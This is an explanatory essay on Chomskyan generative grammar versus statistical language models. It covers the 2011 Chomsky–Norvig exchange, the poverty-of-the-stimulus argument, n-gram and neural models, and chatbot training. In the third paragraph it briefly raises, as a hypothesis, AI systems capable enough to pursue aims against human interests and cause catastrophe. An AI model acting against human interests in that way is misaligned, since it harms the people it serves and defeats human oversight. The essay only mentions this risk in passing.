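# Chomskyan linguistics and statistical language models, from the 2011 Norvig exchange to ChatGPT

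## Generative grammar and statistical language models

The American linguist Noam Chomsky began generative grammar in the 1950s as a programme for describing a language by explicit rules. The rules should produce all the grammatical sentences of the language and no others. A language model instead assigns probabilities to strings of words, usually by predicting each word from the words before it. It derives those probabilities from large amounts of text.

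Chomsky has held since the 1950s that word statistics reveal little about grammar. At a May 2011 symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he said that researchers had come to count "approximating unanalyzed data" as success, according to the transcript in Language Log's *Keynote Panel*. Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google, replied with a defense of statistical models in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) extended the criticism in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, arguing that chatbots predict without explaining and cannot tell the possible from the impossible.

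The 2023 essay also claimed that the differences between chatbots and human minds "place significant limitations on what these programs can do". This is a prediction about what AI systems can do, regardless of how they do it, so it bears on the argument that systems able enough to pursue aims against human interests could cause a catastrophe. If learning from text can produce only limited abilities, systems built that way may never become so able. If Chomsky's criticism concerns only what such systems teach linguists about the human mind, it offers no such reassurance.

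### Rules that refer to phrases

In *Syntactic Structures*, Chomsky (1957) illustrated the method with a toy grammar of six rules. Each arrow means "rewrite the symbol on the left as what is on the right". NP stands for noun phrase, VP for verb phrase, T for article and N for noun.

```
Sentence → NP + VP
NP       → T + N
VP       → Verb + NP
T        → the
N        → man, ball
Verb     → hit, took
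```

Start with the symbol Sentence, keep rewriting until only words remain, and one possible result is "the man hit the ball". A tree records how the words group together:

```
             Sentence
            /        \
          NP          VP
         /  \        /  \
        T    N    Verb   NP
        |    |     |    /  \
       the  man   hit  T    N
                       |    |
                      the  ball
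```

The words "hit the ball" form a phrase because they trace back to a single point, the VP, while "man hit" is not a phrase because no point covers just those two adjacent words. The same rules also produce "the ball took the man", which is strange but grammatical. Chomsky distinguished whether a sentence is grammatical from whether it makes sense.

The grammar can generate infinitely many sentences if a noun phrase can also consist of T + N + who + VP, as in "the man who hit the ball". A noun phrase can then contain a verb phrase, which contains another noun phrase, and so on without limit. Chomsky liked to quote the nineteenth-century scholar Wilhelm von Humboldt's remark that a language "makes infinite use of finite means".

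Rewriting rules like these do not capture relations between sentences, such as that between an active sentence and its passive. Chomsky therefore added transformations, rules that turn one structure into another. The best-known example is the rule that forms English yes/no questions.

English speakers turn the statement "The man is happy" into a question by moving "is" to the front: "Is the man happy?" Two rules would produce this result: move the first auxiliary (a helping verb such as "is", "can" or "will"), or move the auxiliary that follows the subject phrase. The rules give different results for "The man who is tall is happy." Moving the first auxiliary produces "Is the man who tall is happy?", which English speakers reject. Moving the auxiliary that follows the subject phrase produces the correct question, "Is the man who is tall happy?", because the first "is" is part of the subject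 phrase "the man who is tall".

The correct rule does not involve counting. Legate and Yang (2002) point out in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments* that the subject can be any length, so the auxiliary that moves has no fixed position in the sentence. Linguists call this property structure dependence because the rule applies to phrases, which nobody can hear directly, rather than to the order of words as such.

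The same property governs meaning. In a 2010 lecture, *Poverty of Stimulus*, Chomsky asked why "Can eagles that fly swim?" is a question about swimming when "fly" is the verb nearer to "can". His answer was that "can" is closer to "swim" in the tree. Structure determines the meaning even when the result is absurd. *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited* (Berwick, Pietroski and colleagues, 2011), which Chomsky co-wrote, gives the example "Was the hiker who fed the granola fed the parking meters?" English allows only the reading that asks whether the hiker was fed parking meters, not the more sensible one that asks whether a hiker who was fed granola then fed some parking meters.

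Chomsky thinks structure dependence holds in every human language. One can easily invent a language that breaks it, for instance with a rule that inserts a word after every third word of a sentence. Linguists use the term "impossible language" for an invented language with rules that no human language uses.

### What speakers know and how they come to know it

When people talk, they abandon sentences, lose track and make slips. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky therefore separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on actual occasions. A generative grammar describes competence, and Chomsky complained even then that it was misread as a model of how people produce or understand sentences. Recorded speech and text are performance, and on his view they supply evidence about the knowledge behind them but cannot be the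 subject matter of linguistics. The distinction explains much of his coolness towards language models, which learn from such records. It also has a drawback. As Futrell and Mahowald (2025) point out in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, nobody observes competence in people or in machines, so linguists must infer it from performance in both cases.

Speakers of different languages share much of what they know about language. Eighteenth-century grammarians used the term "universal grammar" for whatever all languages have in common. Chomsky gave the term a biological meaning, the set of inborn constraints that limit which languages a human child can acquire. Hardly anyone denies that children are born with something that helps them learn language, since kittens in the same house do not learn English. Norvig calls it undeniable that humans have some innate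 capacity for language. The two camps disagree about whether that capacity is specific to language or part of a more general ability, and Norvig doubts that anyone knows.

Chomsky's main reason for thinking that children have biases specific to language is the poverty of the stimulus, a gap between what children hear and what they end up knowing. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) lays out the reasoning in steps. A child has to find the correct rule among many candidates. The speech the child hears is finite and noisy, and it fits several of the candidates. Children still settle reliably on the correct one. A general-purpose learner would have no obvious way to do this, so children must have language-specific biases that steer them.

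Question formation fits the pattern well. "Is the man happy?" is compatible with both of the rules above, and only a sentence with an auxiliary inside its subject can show which one a speaker is using. Legate and Yang estimate that such sentences make up less than 0.1 per cent of what adults say to children. Yet when Crain and Nakayama (1987), in *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, prompted thirty children aged three to five to ask yes/no questions, they found no sign that the children had tried the rule that moves the first auxiliary. Later work has found occasional errors that fit that rule, though children still clearly favour the correct one.

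The argument has two weak points. The first is the premise that children hear too little evidence. Estimates of what a child hears by the age of five run from 6 to 60 million words. Sentences in child-directed speech average about five words, so even 10 million words make two million sentences, and a tenth of one per cent of that is two thousand. Whether two thousand examples at most are too few depends on the learner. Children may also learn from indirect evidence, since many other constructions show that English is built from phrases. The second weak point is the last step, because the inductive bias a child needs does not have to be specific to language. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data, and every learner needs one. Without it, a child would have no reason to reject a rule that moves the auxiliary whose position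 is a prime number, a candidate that Legate and Yang list.

### Predicting the next word

A language model rests on an identity from probability theory, the chain rule. The probability of a whole string of words equals the product of the probabilities of each word given all the words before it:

P(w₁…wₙ) = ∏ P(wᵢ | w₁…wᵢ₋₁)

For "the man hit the ball" this means the probability that a text begins with "the", times the probability of "man" after "the", times the probability of "hit" after "the man", and so on to "ball". The rule is exact and assumes nothing about language, but the probabilities are hard to find. Most long strings of words have never occurred before, so no one can count what usually follows them.

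An n-gram model gets round this by forgetting. It predicts each word from only the n−1 words before it. With n = 3 the approximation is

P(wᵢ | w₁…wᵢ₋₁) ≈ P(wᵢ | wᵢ₋₂ wᵢ₋₁)

and the numbers come from counting. To estimate how likely "ball" is after "hit the", divide the number of times "hit the ball" occurs in a body of text by the number of times "hit the" occurs. Even this is a lot of counting. Norvig works out that a vocabulary of 100,000 words requires a quadrillion (10¹⁵) such probabilities. Most of those combinations never turn up in any text, so engineers apply smoothing, which gives unseen combinations a small probability in place of zero.

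An n-gram model ignores any words outside its window. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the form "are" depends on "keys", four words earlier, so a model with n below five cannot capture the agreement. Any larger n has the same limitation once enough words separate the two.

Neural language models still use the chain rule, but they replace the table of counts with a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. The network represents each word (in practice often a piece of a word) as a list of numbers, combines the lists for all the words so far, and outputs a probability for every possible next word. During training, it predicts the next word at each point in a text, and a procedure then slightly adjusts all the parameters so that the actual next word would have received a higher probability. After training on billions of words, words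 that behave alike have similar lists, so what the network learns about "the dog barked" carries over to "the hound barked". The network can also use a longer context than counting allows. In the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, each position can draw directly on any earlier position in the context, with weights that the network computes afresh for each text. A large language model (LLM) is a neural language model that has billions of parameters and is trained on very large amounts of text.

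The usual measure of a language model's success is perplexity, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) compared models on 9.6 million words of speech addressed to children. A 5-gram model with good smoothing reached a perplexity of 24.37, and a transformer reached 19.69. The transformer's lower perplexity is a real improvement, but perplexity averages over every word in a text, and few of those words test a model's grammar.

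Raw probability doesn't show whether a sentence is grammatical either. Futrell and Mahowald note that GPT-2, a 2019 LLM, gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" only about 2⁻⁵⁵, because "crustaceans" and "expired" are rarer words. Researchers therefore use minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The keys to the cabinet are" and "The keys to the cabinet is". If the model gives the acceptable version the higher probability across many pairs with varied wording, the difference is hard to attribute to rare words.

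### From language model to chatbot

A language model writes text by picking a next word according to its probabilities, adding it to the string and repeating. This process alone makes a poor assistant. Given a question, the model may well continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet.

Developers therefore train the language model further. They first show it examples of good answers. Then people compare alternative answers from the model and mark the better one, and a second network learns to predict their ratings. Developers adjust the language model's parameters so that it produces answers the second network predicts people would rate highly. This is reinforcement learning, or training by reward, and ChatGPT was trained this way. From about 2024, developers added a great deal of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as solving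 mathematics problems with known solutions or writing programs that must pass tests. They rewarded models for correct results, and the models learned to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering.

A chatbot still produces text one word piece at a time, but its probabilities reflect what earned a reward in training as well as what a human writer would have put next. An n-gram model's probabilities estimate only the latter. This difference matters for any argument that uses "it only predicts text" to draw conclusions about what a chatbot can do.

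### Timeline

- 1948: Claude Shannon, an American mathematician, publishes his theory of communication, in which he approximates English by choosing each word according to the one before.
- 1956–57: Chomsky argues that no model of this type can produce all and only the sentences of English, and concludes in *Syntactic Structures* that probabilistic models give "no particular insight" into some basic problems of syntax.
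- Late 1980s onwards: statistical methods take over language engineering. Norvig, who had spent about 14 years trying to make logical rules work, is among those who switch.
- 2011: Chomsky speaks at MIT in early May, and Norvig's reply is out by the end of the month. A leading neural model of that year writes sentences such as "The wild pasteured with consistent street forests".
- 2017: researchers at Google introduce the transformer.
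- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 8 March 2023: the New York Times publishes the essay by Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull.
- Late 2026: chatbots write fluent, grammatical English, and the argument has moved on to what that fluency shows about human language. In February Yang and colleagues reported that neural models given only 10 million words do better than chance on four classic poverty-of-the-stimulus problems, but gain less than children do from hearing more.

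## Chomsky's case that prediction is not explanation

On 3 May 2011, MIT opened a symposium on brains, minds and machines with a panel of six scientists, including Chomsky. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who chaired the panel, said many people thought that AI and cognitive science were moving towards learning from huge amounts of statistical information, although probabilities had played little part in the classic work, including generative grammar. He asked Chomsky and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky what they thought of this. Chomsky answered for a few minutes. Time then ran out, according to the transcript in MIT's *Brains, Minds and Machines*, and neither Minsky nor anyone else replied.

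In his reply later that month, Norvig quoted a press summary of these remarks. Language Log's *Norvig channels Shannon contra Chomsky* reprints the passage, in which Chomsky likens statistical researchers to people who simulate a bee's dance without trying to understand why the bee dances. In the verbatim transcript, his comparison is about swarming bees and does not mention a simulated dance. The summary also omits his concession that the statistical method would predict better than the scientists do.

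### Bees and leaves

Chomsky told the panel that statistical work on language had produced some successes and many failures. The successes he knew of combined statistics with "fundamental properties of language". He said work that ignored the structure of language succeeded only if success meant approximating unanalysed data, a notion of success he called "novel in the history of science".

Chomsky illustrated the point with research on bee communication. Scientists in that field run complicated experiments, such as having bees fly to an island to see whether they leave an odour trail. Someone could instead film a great many swarms and analyse the tapes statistically. According to the transcript on Language Log, Chomsky expected this person to predict the next swarm better than the bee scientists could, but said the scientists "wouldn't care because they're not trying to do that". They want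 to know how bees pass on information, which predicting the next swarm would not explain. The island experiment is a way of isolating one possible means.

His other comparison is with physics. Physicists study balls rolling down frictionless planes, which do not exist in nature. Someone who filmed everything outside Chomsky's office window, he argued, could predict what would happen there next far better than "anybody in the physics department". Physics would be a failure if a science were judged by how well it approximates the data. Since nobody thinks physics is a failure, Chomsky concluded that this is the wrong measure.

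Chomsky's objection depends largely on the word "unanalyzed", which describes data that mix the effects of several causes. A film of a falling leaf, for example, records only the combined effect of gravity, air resistance and wind. Chomsky had given a linguistic parallel in a lecture the year before, when he complained of people who model a body of text without separating out factors such as "memory restrictions on embedding". English grammar lets a speaker put one clause inside another without limit, as in "the rat the cat the dog chased bit died", but listeners lose track after two or three. A linguist wants to know whether such sentences are rare because of grammar or because of human memory, but a model fitted to recorded speech will give them almost no probability in either case.

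Chomsky's argument is compatible with statistical models being useful. He said that more tapes and more statistics would make the approximation "better and better", and he named no limit to the improvement. The 2011 argument therefore gives no reason to expect such models to perform poorly. Another panellist, the computer scientist Patrick Winston, illustrated the position with the Romans, who had working catapults and could improve them, although nobody understood catapults before Newtonian mechanics.

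### Finding words in running speech

Chomsky described one piece of statistical work that he approved of. People do not pause between words, so an infant hears "prettybaby" and has to find the boundary. Gambell and Yang (2005), in *Word Segmentation*, trace one solution to several authors, including Chomsky himself in 1955. It uses the transitional probability (TP) from one syllable to the next:

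TP(A → B) = (number of times B follows A) / (number of times A occurs)

Within a word, the next syllable is fairly predictable, but almost anything can follow the end of a word. In "pretty baby", the transitional probability (TP) from "pre" to "tty" is therefore high, and the TP from "tty" to "ba" is low. A learner can put a word boundary wherever the TP is lower than the TPs on either side. Eight-month-old infants can do something similar. After hearing two minutes of an artificial language, they can pick out its three-syllable words.

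Chomsky told the panel that he had taken the method for granted and that Charles Yang, a former MIT student, had shown that it fails for English. In *Universal Grammar, statistics or both?*, Yang (2004) tested it on 226,178 words of speech to children, which he had already divided into syllables. Of the words the program proposed, 41.6 per cent were real, and it found only 23.3 per cent of the actual words. Adults mostly use short words with children, and a single-syllable word is followed by another 85 per cent of the time. The method marks a word boundary where the TP is lower than at the neighbouring joins, so it cannot find both of the adjacent boundaries in "big bad wolf". Chomsky's summary, that the method "basically gives syllables", does not quite match this test, because Yang supplied the syllables.

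Yang then built one fact about sound structure into the program, that a word has at most one main stress. Two stressed syllables must therefore belong to different words, so the program splits "big bad wolf" into three words without using probabilities. It uses them only to decide where between two stresses the boundary falls. With this constraint, 73.5 per cent of the words the program proposed were real, and it found 71.2 per cent of the actual words. Chomsky considered this the right way to use statistics. He did not mention that Yang's most successful program used no transitional probabilities. It relied on stress and on remembering words it had already found, and its scores on the same two measures were 81.5 and 90.1 per cent.

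The example looks less clear-cut now. Börschinger and Johnson (2014), in *Exploring the Role of Stress in Bayesian Word Segmentation using Adaptor Grammars*, built a program that looks for a compact vocabulary to account for the speech, and found that it could learn the one-stress rule while it was finding the words, without having the rule built in. They also point out that Yang's highest score depends on treating every word as stressed, including words like "the" and "of", which is unrealistic because function words make up about half of what children hear. However, their program started with a general template for syllables, so it still used some linguistic structure. And a program that Lignos and Yang published in 2010, which used syllable structure instead of distributional statistics, still scored about 85 per cent when they reduced the stress in the input and made its memory unreliable.

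In *BabyLM's First Words*, Goriely and Buttery (2025) relied on even less built-in structure. They trained small neural language models only to predict the next phoneme, or speech sound, in speech to and around children in 31 languages, with all word boundaries removed. A simple classifier could then locate the boundaries from the networks' internal numbers, much better than it could from untrained networks. About 180,000 words of speech were enough. The researchers had already sorted the sounds into phonemes and marked where each utterance ended, and they do not claim that children learn this way. Still, the result comes close to a success of the kind Chomsky said he did not know of, finding word boundaries without built-in properties of language.

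### What Chomsky wanted instead

Chomsky made his case at greater length in an Atlantic interview, *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong* (Katz, 2012). Katz introduced it with the three levels at which the MIT neuroscientist David Marr proposed to study a system such as vision. The computational level specifies the task, which for vision means identifying the objects in view from an image on the retina. The algorithmic level specifies a procedure that performs the task, and the implementation level specifies how cells carry it out.

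Chomsky favored establishing what a system does before looking for its machinery. He observed that biologists have the full wiring diagram of a worm with about 300 neurons but still cannot predict what the worm will do, and he suggested that they may be looking in the wrong place.

But he doubted that Marr's scheme suits language. Marr designed it for systems that process input, and Chomsky thinks knowledge of language is more like knowledge of arithmetic. A few axioms determine the answer to every addition, but they are not a procedure for adding. To add 7 and 6, one person may go up to 10 and then add the remaining 3, while another uses a different method. We can ask what a person knows and how the brain embodies it, but the question of which algorithm they follow arises only when they use that knowledge. This is the distinction between competence and performance again, and it explains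 why a better language model would not have changed his mind. A language model is a procedure for continuing a text, so on his terms even a perfect one would describe only the use of language, not the knowledge of it.

Chomsky traced his preferred method to Galileo. Scientists first set aside whatever they take to be irrelevant, as someone studying digestion would set aside stomach flu. They look for principles in the simplified system and bring the complications back later. A linguist using this method starts by being puzzled by something everyone takes for granted, such as the fact that "can" in "Can eagles that fly swim?" goes with the more distant verb, "swim". Counting words would be an easier computation, yet no language uses it. Chomsky's tentative explanation is that word order plays no part in the system that builds sentences and enters only when people pronounce them. That may be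 wrong, but a model that merely reproduces the pattern does not address why languages work this way. Chomsky said that with enough statistics one could approximate the whole archive of the Wall Street Journal and "learn nothing about the language".

Katz wrote in the introduction that Chomsky had criticised AI for an approach "reminiscent of behaviorism", the school of psychology that B. F. Skinner led and Chomsky helped to overthrow. Behaviourists explained what animals and people do by associations between actions and their rewards or punishments. The comparison to behaviourism is in Katz's words. Chomsky did not mention behaviourism in his answer at MIT, and the closest he came in the interview was to say that neuroscience had been dominated by "associationism". The comparison is a reasonable criticism of n-gram models, which are little more than tables of which words follow which. It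 fits neural networks less well, because Goriely and Buttery found their word boundaries by examining the networks' internal representations, which Skinner saw no need for. Chomsky also wasn't calling for a return to the older, rule-based AI, and said he had always thought it "way too optimistic".

### Whether scientists ignore raw data

Mark Liberman, a phonetician who had taken Chomsky's courses as a student, responded in June 2011 in Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science*. He saw two arguments in Chomsky's comparisons, one about the goals of science (explanation over prediction) and one about its methods (contrived experiments over observation of nature). He largely accepted the first. He wrote that explanation is the key motive of science and that scientists often have to abstract away from messy details. But he thought Chomsky was wrong about the methods, including how scientists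 study bees.

Karl von Frisch, who won a Nobel Prize in 1973 for his work on bees, took up the subject because a distinguished colleague had concluded from laboratory tests that bees were colour-blind, which anyone who had watched them among flowers had reason to doubt. Von Frisch warned that with excessively elaborate apparatus "Nature herself may escape us". His student Martin Lindauer recorded how a single bee spent the 25 days of its life. In 2005 another group published radar tracks of bees flying to food that a dancing bee had signalled, but they tracked only 17 bees because each one needed a transponder glued to it. Liberman suspected that bee scientists would be delighted to have tracks of millions of bees.

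Physicists also use large collections of observations. Liberman cited a 1981 survey of 2,400 galaxies that gave an early hint of how galaxies cluster into filaments separated by vast voids. Readers of his post added that Kepler found his laws of planetary motion in Tycho Brahe's records, and that particle physicists look for anomalies in the statistics of billions of collisions.

A defender of Chomsky can answer that none of these data were unanalysed. Planets move through nearly empty space under one dominant force, so their motion is already close to the idealised case that Galileo had to imagine. Particle physicists use theory to decide what to collide and what to record. Chomsky made a similar reply when Katz objected that biologists do compare sick people with healthy ones. He said they can do so because they already know a lot about digestion, "otherwise you wouldn't know what to compare".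 He also said that Gregor Mendel, who inferred units of heredity from counts of plants, "let the theory guide the data" and dismissed some counts that did not fit. On this view, recorded speech is more like the leaves than the planets, because too many causes affect it.

I think this answer succeeds, but at a price.

It drops the objection to large bodies of observation and keeps only the objection to using them thoughtlessly, which Liberman shares. One of Chomsky's own examples also shows that even a careful, controlled experiment can mislead. Around 1640 someone grew a willow in a weighed quantity of dried earth, gave it nothing but water, and found that the earth weighed the same afterwards. The natural conclusion was that water turns into wood, because nobody yet knew about photosynthesis.

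### Whether a worse predictor can be a better theory

Galileo's law of falling bodies predicts the path of a leaf badly, and predictions based on the films from the window would be better. But the law also covers a cannonball or a hammer dropped on the Moon, whose fall can't be predicted from films of leaves. So a theory can predict everyday data less accurately than its rival and still be better, because it predicts well in conditions that nobody has yet recorded. If it also did worse in the cases chosen to test it, there would be little reason to prefer it.

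This makes Chomsky's contrast between prediction and explanation less sharp than it sounds. The island experiment with the bees itself tests a prediction. One of Liberman's readers objected that Newton, too, predicted the effects of gravity without explaining its cause. Liberman replied on Language Log that Chomsky surely still admires Newton, and guessed that this is because Newton derived complex motions from a few simple laws, a step that is far from obvious. Fitting a curve to past observations involves no such step.

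The same standard can be applied to grammar. A generative grammar predicts that English speakers will reject "Is the man who tall is happy?", even if they have never heard it, but it doesn't assign probabilities to the next word in a text. If predicting such judgments is what counts, minimal pairs are a fairer test of a language model than perplexity.

### Learning from what nobody says

Chomsky repeated his criticism at University College London in October 2011. He said that research on Bayesian learning from raw data had "zero results", and compared it to predicting statistically how objects move about in the street. The linguist Geoffrey Pullum was in the audience. Pullum (2011), in *Remarks by Noam Chomsky in London*, replied that linguists had something to learn from Bayes' theorem even if they never built a statistical model. The theorem gives the probability of a generalisation G in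 the light of evidence E:

P(G | E) ∝ P(G) × P(E | G)

The first factor on the right is how plausible G was beforehand, and the second is how probable the evidence would be if G were true. The second factor lets a learner draw conclusions from what is missing. English speakers say "She's taller than I am" and never "She's taller than I'm". Some linguists had argued that children could not learn this ban from experience, because hearing correct sentences doesn't show that other sentences are wrong.

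Suppose a child is choosing between a grammar that allows the short form at the end of a clause and one that forbids it, and that speakers would use the short form half the time if the grammar allowed it. The chance of hearing ten full forms in a row is then (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, under the permissive grammar and 1 under the strict one. Children hear far more than ten such sentences, and ten are enough to favour the strict grammar by about a thousand to one.

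This is an explanation in Chomsky's sense, since it shows how a certain kind of knowledge could arise without anyone having to approximate a body of text. Pullum thought it "pretty much demolished" the argument from missing evidence. It does refute the claim that children cannot learn a prohibition from correct sentences alone, but the child still needs an inductive bias to compare those two grammars in the first place. Yang makes the same point about the infants who track syllables, since they could just as well have tracked rhymes. Chomsky told Katz that an ape can do roughly the same statistics as a human infant but does not acquire language from them.

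Pullum saw no harm in the Bayesian research even if it turned out to be a dead end. He wrote that linguists can learn from watching a model fail and that clever people get bored with work that goes nowhere. The psychologist Roger Brown told Pullum in 1968 that he had given up behaviourism ten years earlier because he found the work dull, and that Chomsky's famous review of Skinner had nothing to do with it.

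## Norvig's case for statistical models

Pullum defended statistics as a way to explain how children learn. Norvig went further in his reply to Chomsky, arguing that language itself is probabilistic, so a theory without probabilities cannot describe it correctly. He also argued that Chomsky was mistaken about what scientists count as success.

Norvig has revised the essay more than once. The first version, from May 2011, opened with the press summary of the panel, and he later added the transcript. The January 2019 and July 2026 versions differ in wording in a few important places.

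### Five claims and five replies

Norvig takes Chomsky to be making five claims and answers each of them.

| Claim | Reply |
|---|---|
| The engineering success of language models has no bearing on science. | Science and engineering develop together. A system that works is evidence, though not proof, that the model behind it is right. |
| Describing the facts of language accurately is like collecting butterflies. Science looks for principles. | Science needs both facts and theories, and scientists have mostly spent their time gathering facts. |
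| Nobody can understand a statistical model, so it offers no insight. | Nobody can read billions of parameters one by one, but researchers can study where a model fails and how much data it needs. |
| The models simulate language in the wrong way. People turn a meaning into a tree and the tree into words, without consulting a table of probabilities. | A table of word sequences cannot model all of language, but neither can a grammar of trees without probabilities. A good model needs probabilities as well as syntax, meaning and context. |
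| There is a proof that statistical models cannot learn language, so language must be innate. | The proof concerns formal languages and a task that no child faces. |

Norvig's account of Chomsky's views goes well beyond Chomsky's brief panel answer to Pinker. In the Language Log transcript, Chomsky does not mention butterflies, a proof of unlearnability or models that nobody can understand. Norvig was drawing on decades of Chomsky's writing, which he summarizes reasonably well. Liberman called the account "mostly accurate" on Language Log.

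Norvig's essay also quotes the transcript with an unmarked cut between "a lot of failures" and "There is a notion of success". In the omitted passage, Chomsky described the successes he knew of, which combined statistics with properties of language, and praised the work on finding words in speech. So Norvig is wrong to write that Chomsky "dismisses all probabilistic models". A second cut, which Norvig does mark, removes Chomsky's statement that the new notion of success had developed in "computational cognitive science". Chomsky was criticising research on the mind, but much of Norvig's evidence comes from search engines and translation programs.

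Norvig's revisions give engineering a larger place in science and make a more cautious claim about the human mind. In January 2019 he wrote that engineering success "is not the goal or the measure of science". By July 2026 he had changed this to "not the sole goal". The 2019 text called it "much more likely" that people learn language by something like statistical inference, while the later text says only that they could. He also dropped a complaint that Chomsky pushes "the needle so far towards theory over facts".

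### Fitted models and probabilistic models

People often use "statistical" for two different properties, and Norvig separates them. A statistical or trained model is one whose values come from data. A probabilistic model gives a range of possible outcomes with a probability for each, where a deterministic model gives a single answer. Newton's law of gravitation has the first property without the second:

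F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r. Physicists had to estimate the constant G from experiments with random errors, so the model is trained. Once G is known, the formula gives one exact force, so the model is also deterministic. An n-gram model is trained too, but it is probabilistic. Chomsky's toy grammar of six rules is deterministic and involves no training.

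Norvig assumes that Chomsky accepts the law of gravitation and objects only to models with enormous numbers of parameters. His other example from physics is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its temperature, its volume and the number of molecules. The law treats the molecules statistically instead of tracking each one, yet it both predicts and explains how gases behave well. A probabilistic model can therefore give insight. But the gas law fits on one line, so it does not show that a model with a quadrillion parameters can give insight too.

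Any deterministic model is a probabilistic model in which every probability is 0 or 1, so Norvig concludes that any valid objection to probabilistic models would have to be that they are too expressive. He means this as a defence, but it comes close to Chomsky's real worry that a model flexible enough to fit any pattern does not explain why human languages show some patterns and never others.

Chomsky had also objected that a child cannot learn the values of 10⁹ parameters in a childhood of 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, because that would mean learning ten values a second. Norvig replies that nobody proposes learning them one at a time, since a training procedure can set large groups of them together. He adds that adults do know billions of facts about their language, such as that an important football match is "the big game" and not "the large game". He gives no count to support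 the billions, but his point about training is sound and also applies to neural networks.

### I before E except after C

To compare a rule with a statistical model, Norvig tested the school spelling rule "I before E except after C" on a trillion words of English text. For each letter sequence, he calculated the probability that a word picked at random from the text contains it.

| | IE | EI |
|---|---|---|
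| After C | 0.0014 | 0.0005 |
| After other letters | 0.0163 | 0.0041 |
| Total | 0.0177 | 0.0046 |

(His own table gives 0.163 for IE after other letters. This is a misprint, because his calculation uses 0.0163 and only that value fits the total.)

The short rule "I before E" is right whenever a word has IE:

0.0177 / (0.0177 + 0.0046) = 0.793

The full rule is right when IE follows another letter and when EI follows C:

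(0.0163 + 0.0005) / (0.0163 + 0.0005 + 0.0014 + 0.0041) = 0.753

Adding "except after C" to "I before E" makes the rule less accurate. The exception makes the rule correct for words like "receive" (combined frequency 0.0005) but incorrect for words like "science", "society", "ancient" and "species" (0.0014), which are almost three times as common.

Norvig does not claim that these counts explain English spelling. He writes that a model with the probabilities of all four-letter sequences could be "ten times more accurate" but would give no concise insight. Such insight would require a model that includes information about sounds, syllables and the languages that words come from.

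This concession helps Chomsky. Many teachers restrict the rule to words in which the two letters spell an "ee" sound, which excludes "science", "society" and "ancient". The count groups these words with "receive" because it is based only on spelling, so it is a small example of fitting unanalysed data. It also counts a common word like "their" every time it occurs, although hardly any adult needs a rule to spell it.

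Norvig's other example is the nine justices of the US Supreme Court, who all shake hands with one another when they meet. With n justices, there are n(n − 1)/2 handshakes. A table of the answers for n from 0 to 9 describes the same facts, so Norvig says that any preference for the formula must rest on something other than the theory itself. But he grants that the formula is more useful if Congress adds a tenth justice, because it gives the new answer, 45, which isn't in the table. Galileo's law has the same advantage over films of falling leaves. Norvig and Chomsky agree that a short formula is worth having, but they disagree about whether language has one.

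### Breiman's two cultures

The essay's title alludes to a 2001 paper by the statistician Leo Breiman, *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. Breiman pictured nature as a black box that turns inputs into outputs. As Norvig summarises him, 98 per cent of statisticians belong to a "data modeling" culture. They assume that something fairly simple happens inside the box, such as a straight-line relation with random noise, and use data to estimate the slope. The other 2 per cent, along with many researchers in AI and biology, belong to an "algorithmic modeling" culture. They fit a complicated procedure, such as a neural network, and judge it by how well it predicts new cases, without expecting its inner workings to resemble nature's.

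Breiman sided with the minority. He argued that if the assumed line fits nature badly, the conclusions describe the line rather than nature. Norvig recalls the leader of the Viking missions to Mars saying that his job was to land on the geologists' model of Mars. For complex problems, several simple models often fit about equally well, so the data cannot show which is true. Breiman was willing to give up the search for nature's formula in exchange for accurate predictions.

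Norvig puts Chomsky in Breiman's data modelling culture because Chomsky wants a theory simple enough to understand, "like a linear regression model". The comparison is loose, because Breiman's data modellers estimate their models from observations, while Norvig complains that Chomsky gives up on fitting what people actually say.

Norvig's example is a proposal Chomsky made in 1981. Spanish speakers can say "Tengo hambre" ("have hunger") without a word for "I", while English speakers say "I'm hungry". Chomsky attributed the difference to a parameter with two settings, one for each type of language. Under his proposal, a small set of such parameters would describe how all languages differ. But English speakers drop pronouns too, as Norvig shows with "Wouldn't be prudent", "Found it!" and "Looks good to me!"

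A linguist could answer that in all these examples the missing pronoun would have come at the start of the sentence. Spanish speakers also drop pronouns later in a sentence, as in "Creo que tiene hambre" ("I think that he is hungry"), but no English speaker says "I think that is hungry" with this meaning. A single switch is too crude for English, as the essay says, but the exceptions still follow a rule that someone who only counted dropped pronouns would miss.

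### What the engineering record supports

Norvig listed the best language technology of about 2011. Every major search engine and speech recogniser was trained and probabilistic. Machine translation covered some 4,000 pairs of languages, and a statistical system was the best for every pair except Japanese and English, where a statistical system tied with a hybrid one. He acknowledged that one program for working out which words refer to the same thing used mostly hand-written rules and did as well as its statistical rivals. A successful program for labelling parts of speech also used deterministic rules, though it had learned them from data. Norvig also said that the intellectual heirs of Claude Shannon earn several trillion dollars a year, while Chomsky's earn well under one billion.

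The gap has widened since, because today's chatbots are also trained and probabilistic. But a working system is good evidence for a theory only if the system would probably fail if the theory were false. Conscious Entities' *Butterfly collecting*, a blog post written soon after the symposium, imagines that astronomers had tables so large that we could predict every eclipse "without it ever dawning on us" that gravity was responsible. The post makes the same point about Google Translate, which at the time matched phrases across a huge store of translated texts, and judges Chomsky "essentially right".

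Neural networks have since replaced the translation systems on the 2011 list. The two kinds of system work quite differently inside, so their success cannot show that both work as the human mind does. It does support the assumption behind both, that a machine can learn the patterns it needs from text. This is a substantial result, though Chomsky did not deny it in his argument on the panel.

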